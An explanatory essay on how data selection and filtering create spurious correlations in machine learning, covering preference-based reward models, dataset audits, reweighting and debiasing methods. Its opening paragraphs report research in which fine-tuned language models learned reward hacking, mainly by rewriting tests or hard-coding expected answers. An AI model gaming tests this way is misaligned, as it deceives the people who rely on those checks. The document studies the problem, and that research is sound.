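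Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the kept examples and then used reinforcement learning, with the test result as the main reward. Only two of eight models learned to hack without the fine-tuning stage. Some of the others also learned to hack when they were fine-tuned first, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually did so 96 per cent of the time. These models almost never hacked immediately after fine-tuning, so checking them at that point would have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, which shows that the data alone don't determine the outcome.

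The researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of dataset size. In all three small models they tested, hacking began latest with the 5 per cent set. One model reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent with any of the three sets. Another levelled off at a rate of about 19 per cent with the 5 per cent set and 45 to 52 per cent with the other two.

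Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned a method of cheating from the examples. It hacked almost entirely by rewriting the test, while a model that had discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the models more often wrote the expected answers directly into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent afterwards. A language model judged whether solutions cheated, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

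When the researchers removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero. This model also solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other method they tried. Filtering on true correctness worked here even though the reward in the next stage still had the loophole. The honest examples came from a model that hadn't been told to pass the tests at any cost, which may be why training on them didn't lead to cheating, unlike training on Azarbal and colleagues' examples.

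### What a reward model learns from rankings

Many qualities, such as helpfulness, have no simple test, so developers use rankings instead. A standard reward model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a comparison gives no direct evidence about a feature that both answers have to the same degree.

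An early study on simulated robots, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), showed how a reward model can predict rankings well and still reward the wrong thing. The researchers used a known reward to compare robot movements, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the model's score. The results below use their largest datasets, which have 52,326 comparisons for each task.

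| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, every successful movement in the training data brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past it. The robot therefore got a higher score for moving the spoon into or behind the person's head. This is the effect of input-only selection, as in the stars and moons example.

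In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model gave slightly higher scores for faster rotation, which had little effect on the comparisons it was trained on but a large effect when nothing limited how fast a robot could spin. The reward model scored the spinning robot above one that reliably reached the target, so the failure didn't come from training the robot poorly.

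More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 6 to 60 per cent as the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326. It helped far less with reaching, where success rose from 4 to 10 per cent, and hardly at all with scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the reaching robot. Tien and colleagues also found that larger reward models and errors in the preferences could make the problem worse, and that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how the robot would behave.

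Selecting outputs by their score adds bias even if the reward model's errors are random. The score depends on both an output's true quality and the reward model's error, so it is a collider. Among outputs with the same high score, the lower-quality ones must have larger errors in their favour. If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best-scoring of ten outputs will have an average score of about 2.2 but an average quality of only 1.1. Selecting from a larger pool would raise the chosen output's average quality, but on average half of its score would still be error. The robots did worse because their reward models' errors were systematic and grew as training moved them away from the recorded movements.

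### Whose preferences the data record

Rankings also depend on who makes them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse a common arrangement in which users write their own prompts and then choose between two answers. A user's aims or knowledge can be confounders because they can affect both the prompt and the choice. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers more than other users would.

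When users rate answers only to questions they chose to ask, the raters for each kind of question are a selected group. Suppose that experts are 10 per cent of users but write 90 per cent of the specialised questions. If 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of other users prefer the answer with more jargon, that answer wins 75 per cent of the recorded comparisons on these questions. It would win only 35 per cent if randomly chosen users rated the same answers. A reward model trained without information about who the users are would learn the 75 per cent figure.

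Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which recorded choices would show what people would prefer if the answers changed. Nothing unmeasured can affect both what users see and what they choose, and every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so the data may contain few comparisons that show whether people value completeness or length.

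To test the effect of such correlations, the researchers scored answers on truthfulness and on how well they followed instructions. They made the preferences depend one-quarter on truthfulness and three-quarters on instruction-following, then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in training. They tested each reward model on new examples with the same correlation as its training data and on examples with a negative correlation.

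| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points, so an ordinary test set would barely reveal the problem. About half of the ten-point gap in the last row was already there when the features were uncorrelated, so the correlation explains only part of it. The correlation was 0.63 in the full dataset from which the researchers drew their examples.

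A second experiment dealt with users' aims. In its dataset, some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests, and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An earlier research team had added artificial labels for harmlessness on the ordinary requests and helpfulness on the provocative prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always.

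When the two always matched, as in the original data, every reward model did well on matching cases but scored below 55 per cent on mismatched ones, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy on mismatched cases improved as more of them appeared in training. It also improved when the model used one shared representation of the text with a separate output for each aim, and improved further when training discouraged that representation from revealing the rater's aim. Neither change helped much when the training data had no mismatched cases. The researchers also gave the models each rater's aim, which developers who collect ordinary user feedback usually don't know.

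## Can selection effects be found and corrected before deployment?

Developers who design a filter can look for selection effects before they train a model on its output. Waiting is risky because removing the misleading examples later may not undo what the model has learned. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers deleted the examples that had taught their networks a rare false pattern, then trained the networks for another 70 passes (epochs) through the remaining data. The networks still relied on the pattern about as much as before.

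### Auditing a proposed filter

Suppose a company wants a model that judges whether answers on a programming forum are correct. It will pay experts to label the training answers, and to save money it plans to use only answers with at least five upvotes.

An audit begins by listing what affects whether the filter keeps an example. Readers upvote answers that work, but also answers that sound confident, so a filter based on votes selects for both. In the causal diagram, correctness and confidence both affect the number of votes, which determines whether an answer is kept (S). Votes are therefore a collider, and keeping only popular answers means conditioning on S, a consequence of that collider.

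The company then asks whether selection still depends on the label given the model's only input, the answer's text. Whether code works can depend on the software version, which the text often omits, but readers who run the code find out whether it works and vote accordingly. Selection therefore depends on the label even given the text, so by the recoverability theorem the company can't recover the probability that an answer is correct from the kept answers alone.

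To estimate the keep rates, the company draws 1,000 answers at random from the whole forum, has experts label them, and runs the filter.

| | Random sample | Kept | Keep rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 250 | 200 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Correct and hesitant | 250 | 150 | 60% | 1.67 |
| Wrong and confident | 250 | 125 | 50% | 2 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 250 | 25 | 10% | 10 |

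Tone and correctness are unrelated in the random sample. Among the kept answers, 62 per cent of the confident ones are correct, compared with 86 per cent of the hesitant ones. The trained model is therefore likely to treat hesitant wording as a sign of correctness. The company can test this by changing only the tone of answers and measuring how much the model's estimates change. It should also test the model on wrong, hesitant answers from the random sample, since the filter removes most of these.

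The prediction might be wrong, because models don't use every association in their data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers still can't predict a model's behaviour from the design of its dataset, so attempts to reduce bias remain trial and error. Researchers can check a prediction by varying the association and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes with it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), researchers resampled a set of chest X-rays so that patients with and without a condition differed in age by about ten years in one version and hardly at all in another. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a finer test that used ten levels of correlation between the view of an X-ray and effusion, a build-up of fluid. The researchers generated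 a copy of each image as it would look from the other view. The stronger the correlation in training, the more often this edit changed the classifier's answer, while random edits had the same effect at every level.

### Weighting the kept examples

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for selection by giving each kept example a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being kept. In the forum example, the 25 wrong, hesitant answers each get a weight of 10, so together they count as 250. The other groups also count as 250 after weighting, so tone is again unrelated to correctness. During training, the company would multiply each answer's contribution to the error by its weight.

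The correction makes the data noisier, because one odd answer among those 25 counts as ten. For estimating an average, the 500 weighted answers are only about as informative as 268 unweighted ones. The weights are right only if the filter doesn't depend on anything else that matters within each group. If voters also prefer long answers, the company needs to know the keep rates for eight groups instead of four.

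Weighting fails when some kinds of cases are never kept, as with the chest X-rays combined from separate sources. If the company raised the threshold until no wrong, hesitant answers remained, every hesitant answer in the data would be correct, whatever the weights. The company could prevent this by keeping a random tenth of the answers the filter rejects and recording which ones they were. It would then have about 25 wrong, hesitant answers, each with a weight of 10.

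Such records matter because the weights are hard to reconstruct. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that selection is often far too complex for anyone to derive the weights. A developer who stores the threshold and every document's score at each stage, including the scores of rejected documents, can later calculate keep rates for features nobody considered at the time.

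An unfiltered random sample is useful even without weighting, because it can reveal a bias that the selected data would hide. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) gives the example of the Household Pulse Survey, a large online survey in the United States. Its estimates of anxiety and depression during the pandemic looked implausibly high compared with those of a telephone survey with a higher response rate. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If a combination of features occurs on one web page in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 pages will contain about one example.

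### Balancing groups and editing examples

Developers can also correct for a spurious feature during training. Many methods divide the data into groups by label and spurious feature. Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, has four groups because it shows waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The background is the spurious feature, since most waterbirds appear on water.

The simplest method, which *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) adapts, weights examples by the inverse of their group's frequency. This gives each group the same total weight, whereas inverse-probability weighting restores the groups' true proportions. Worst-group training (group DRO) minimises the error on whichever group the model handles worst, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains. Another method retrains only a network's last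 layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the intended feature and the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three limits of these methods. Someone has to supply the group labels, a few examples may not represent a whole group, and each additional spurious feature makes the groups smaller. With two classes and ten yes-or-no features, there would be 2,048 groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), however, separates methods that require group labels for training from those that require them only for validation and those that don't require them at all.

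*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections under hard conditions. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and in the versions with two minority groups, the spurious feature matched the label 98 per cent of the time, so each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst.

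| Task and spurious feature | No correction | Last layer rebalanced | Worst-group training | Counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
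| The same, with one minority group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Rebalancing the last layer worked best on the follicle images, the only dataset that the researchers hadn't resampled. Its smallest group had 93 training images. With only eight images per group, the method usually had little to learn from, because the network had already memorised them. The method's designers recommend using fresh images, but Delzer and Bender reused the training data so that every method had the same information.

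The counterfactual method edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the edit changed the intended feature. If the edit only strengthened the watermark on an unsmiling face, the new image keeps the label "not smiling" and joins the training data. The method can therefore add examples to a group that had none, which neither rebalancing nor worst-group training can do. It needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher that doesn't rely on the shortcut. In these experiments the teacher was a model trained on balanced data. A developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have such a model, so a human expert would take its place. Bender also helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

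Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and trains a model to rely only on features whose relation to the label is stable across them. This works only if the spurious association varies between environments. If the company applied its five-vote rule to ten forums with similar voters, hesitant answers would be correct more often in all ten, and the method would not discard that pattern. Adding an unfiltered forum would help because the pattern would differ there.

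### Removing the easy examples

Adversarial filtering looks for examples that are suspiciously easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. A language model, fine-tuned on a small part of the data, turns every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. The algorithm splits these examples at random many times, training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other.
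3. Each example's score is the share of these tests in which the classifier predicted its label correctly.
4. The algorithm removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process.

On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 62.6 per cent when the researchers trained and tested it on filtered data. With a random subset of the same size, its accuracy was 88.3 per cent, so the smaller dataset explains little of the drop. A model trained on a larger filtered set did better than one trained on all of SNLI when word overlap was misleading, scoring 46 per cent rather than 28 in one such test. On most other outside tests, the two models did about equally well.

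AFLite removes easy examples on the assumption that they are biased, but a review can be easy to classify for a good reason, such as containing the word "delicious". Human accuracy also fell, from 88 to 78 per cent, which suggests that the filtered data had a larger share of ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples. Because AFLite uses the labels to select which examples to keep, developers should audit its output as they would that of any other filter.

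Data pruning, or training on a small part of a dataset, often favours examples that a model finds difficult. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that the usual measures of difficulty mostly reflect the spurious feature. Let α be the share of pictures whose background matches the label. In their simplified model of a neural network, the background dominates early training if

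strength of background × (2α − 1) > strength of bird

When α is 0.95, a background only about 11 per cent stronger is enough to make the network do worse than guessing on pictures with the wrong background, however easy the bird is to recognise. Those pictures therefore all look difficult.

One solution trains one network to learn the easy feature and a second to learn what the first missed, which gives each picture two difficulty scores. Using these scores to choose 10 per cent of the Waterbirds dataset raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network by 11.33 per cent.

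Other researchers add difficult examples instead. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new sentence pairs, and kept each pair that the current classifier got wrong if three judge models agreed on its label. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.48 to 92.60 per cent on SNLI and from 54.67 to 71.99 per cent on MNLI. Higher accuracy on SNLI doesn't prove that the model relied less on shortcuts, because SNLI's test set has many of the same biases as its training set. Requiring the judges to agree is also a form of selection, since it removes pairs that are hard for them to label.

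### When balanced data still produce a biased model

Balancing a dataset helps most when the original bias is strong, as *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) found with coloured digits. But a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith weighted the examples in several text datasets to weaken the association between each of thousands of words and particular labels. The average imbalance between words and labels fell by about 70 per cent in QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, and by about 30 per cent in SNLI.

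They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data and compared its accuracy between examples where a word had its usual label and examples where it didn't. The evidence of bias was weaker than before but still very strong for both datasets, with p-values of at most 0.000012, though p-values don't measure how large the bias was. RoBERTa could have acquired the bias from its earlier training, but simpler networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were biased too.

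One possible reason is that reweighting makes rare examples count for more without adding variety. In the SNLI training data, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 examples labelled as contradictions and only 13 with other labels. To make the three labels equally common for this word, each exception would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction, and the model would still have only 13 examples of "nobody" without a contradiction to learn from. Serrano and colleagues had to leave out a few words, such as "recess", because those words never appeared with one of the labels.

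Balancing single words also made pairs of words less balanced. For 200 randomly chosen pairs in SNLI, the average imbalance roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could learn the old association from these pairs even though the single words were more balanced.

Lack of variety also limited a test with images of faces. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) trained image-compression models on a racially balanced dataset. This reduced racial bias at intermediate levels of compression, but the bias still grew as the images became more compressed. The researchers point out that faces within each racial group varied too little in appearance.

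### Checks from epidemiology

Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect bias they can't measure directly. A negative control repeats an analysis with a variable that should show no effect, so any effect suggests bias. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say this variable must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is compared with, and must be affected by the same sources of bias.

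Posting time could be a negative control for the forum filter. Answers posted at busy hours get more votes, but the hour doesn't affect whether the code works. If the kept answers from quiet hours are correct more often, it is probably because they had to be better to get five votes. The test would mislead the company if experts preferred to post at quiet hours. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's limits, warns that an unexpected association may come from a bias other than the one under study, and that two opposing biases can cancel out, hiding both.

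Machine learning researchers have adopted negative controls, mainly to find shortcuts of any origin. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) recommends training a cancer detector on only the background of tissue slides. The detector should do badly, and if it does well, something other than the tissue must predict the label. Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar check by giving RoBERTa only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. It should have been right about a third of the time but was right 72 per cent of the time, and AFLite reduced this to 48.5 per cent. Neither check can show whether an association came from selection or from a shared source.

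Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured bias would have to be to change a result. Sahoo and colleagues apply it directly to training data. They allow the inputs to affect selection in any way but limit the additional effect of the label to a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the label has no additional effect, which is the condition in the recoverability theorem. Suppose 70 per cent of the kept examples with a certain input have a positive label. If Γ is 2, the true share could be from 40 to 85 per cent.

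Their method trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case that Γ allows. It learns a threshold for each input and weights errors above the threshold by Γ and errors below it by 1/Γ. Sahoo and colleagues trained models on the online health survey and tested them on the telephone survey. Their method balanced accuracy on the two surveys better than one that also limited selection on the inputs. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) extends the approach to choosing treatments.

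The same ratio appeared in the equation for how a document filter changes a language model's next word. The example filter kept 40 per cent of documents where "pathogen" came next and 94 per cent of all documents with the same prefix, so Γ would have to be at least 2.35. If the filter had removed every document where "pathogen" came next, no finite Γ would be large enough. Developers would also need one Γ that held for every prefix and every next word, which makes the method much harder to use on a web corpus than on a survey.

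### Features that nobody listed

The forum audit worked because the company thought to check tone. Serrano and colleagues point out that no list of features can be complete, and that balancing the listed ones may unbalance others. Le Bras and colleagues make a similar objection to any method that relies on researchers' intuitions about bias.

An audit only needs to list the features that affect selection. For a filter based on banned words, the developer can start with those words and whatever tends to accompany them. For human raters or a trained quality filter, there is no obvious point at which the list is complete. In that case, the developer can take a random sample of the unfiltered data, train a classifier on it to distinguish kept documents from rejected ones, and read the documents it classifies most confidently. Any feature those documents share is a candidate for the list.

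Automated searches can also find features that nobody expected, but they are unreliable. Delzer and Bender used a tool that groups images by which parts most influenced a classifier. It separated the groups well in the simple task with squares, but in the smiling task, only 20 per cent of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. For blond hair, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender, which the researchers had deliberately linked to hair colour. Their resampling had apparently linked background to hair colour too, which they hadn't noticed.

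Some corrections don't need a list of spurious features because they assume what such features look like. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an example as a likely exception if the network represents it as closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. The method raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 per cent on average compared with ordinary training. In the paper's model of biased sampling, it works only if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1, where B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the intended one and ρ is how often the spurious feature matches the label. The spurious feature must be more than about 1.05 times as strong as the intended one if it matches 95 per cent of the time, and more than about 2.24 times as strong if it matches 60 per cent of the time. The method could therefore miss a weaker bias.

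GRASP similarly assumes that the unwanted trait causes the largest change in a model's weights, although Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer inspect that change before removing it. McMilin's test for sentences with no right answer must start from a known false association, and minimax-regret training needs some levels where the two goals call for different behavior.

Varying how the data are collected may be the best protection against unlisted features. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends varying known confounders, such as the presence of a particular surgical instrument, within every class. Using several independent sources can also vary features that nobody has identified. If a company commissions its medical answers from five teams instead of one, it doesn't have to notice that the first team uses British spelling, as long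 as some of the other teams don't use it.
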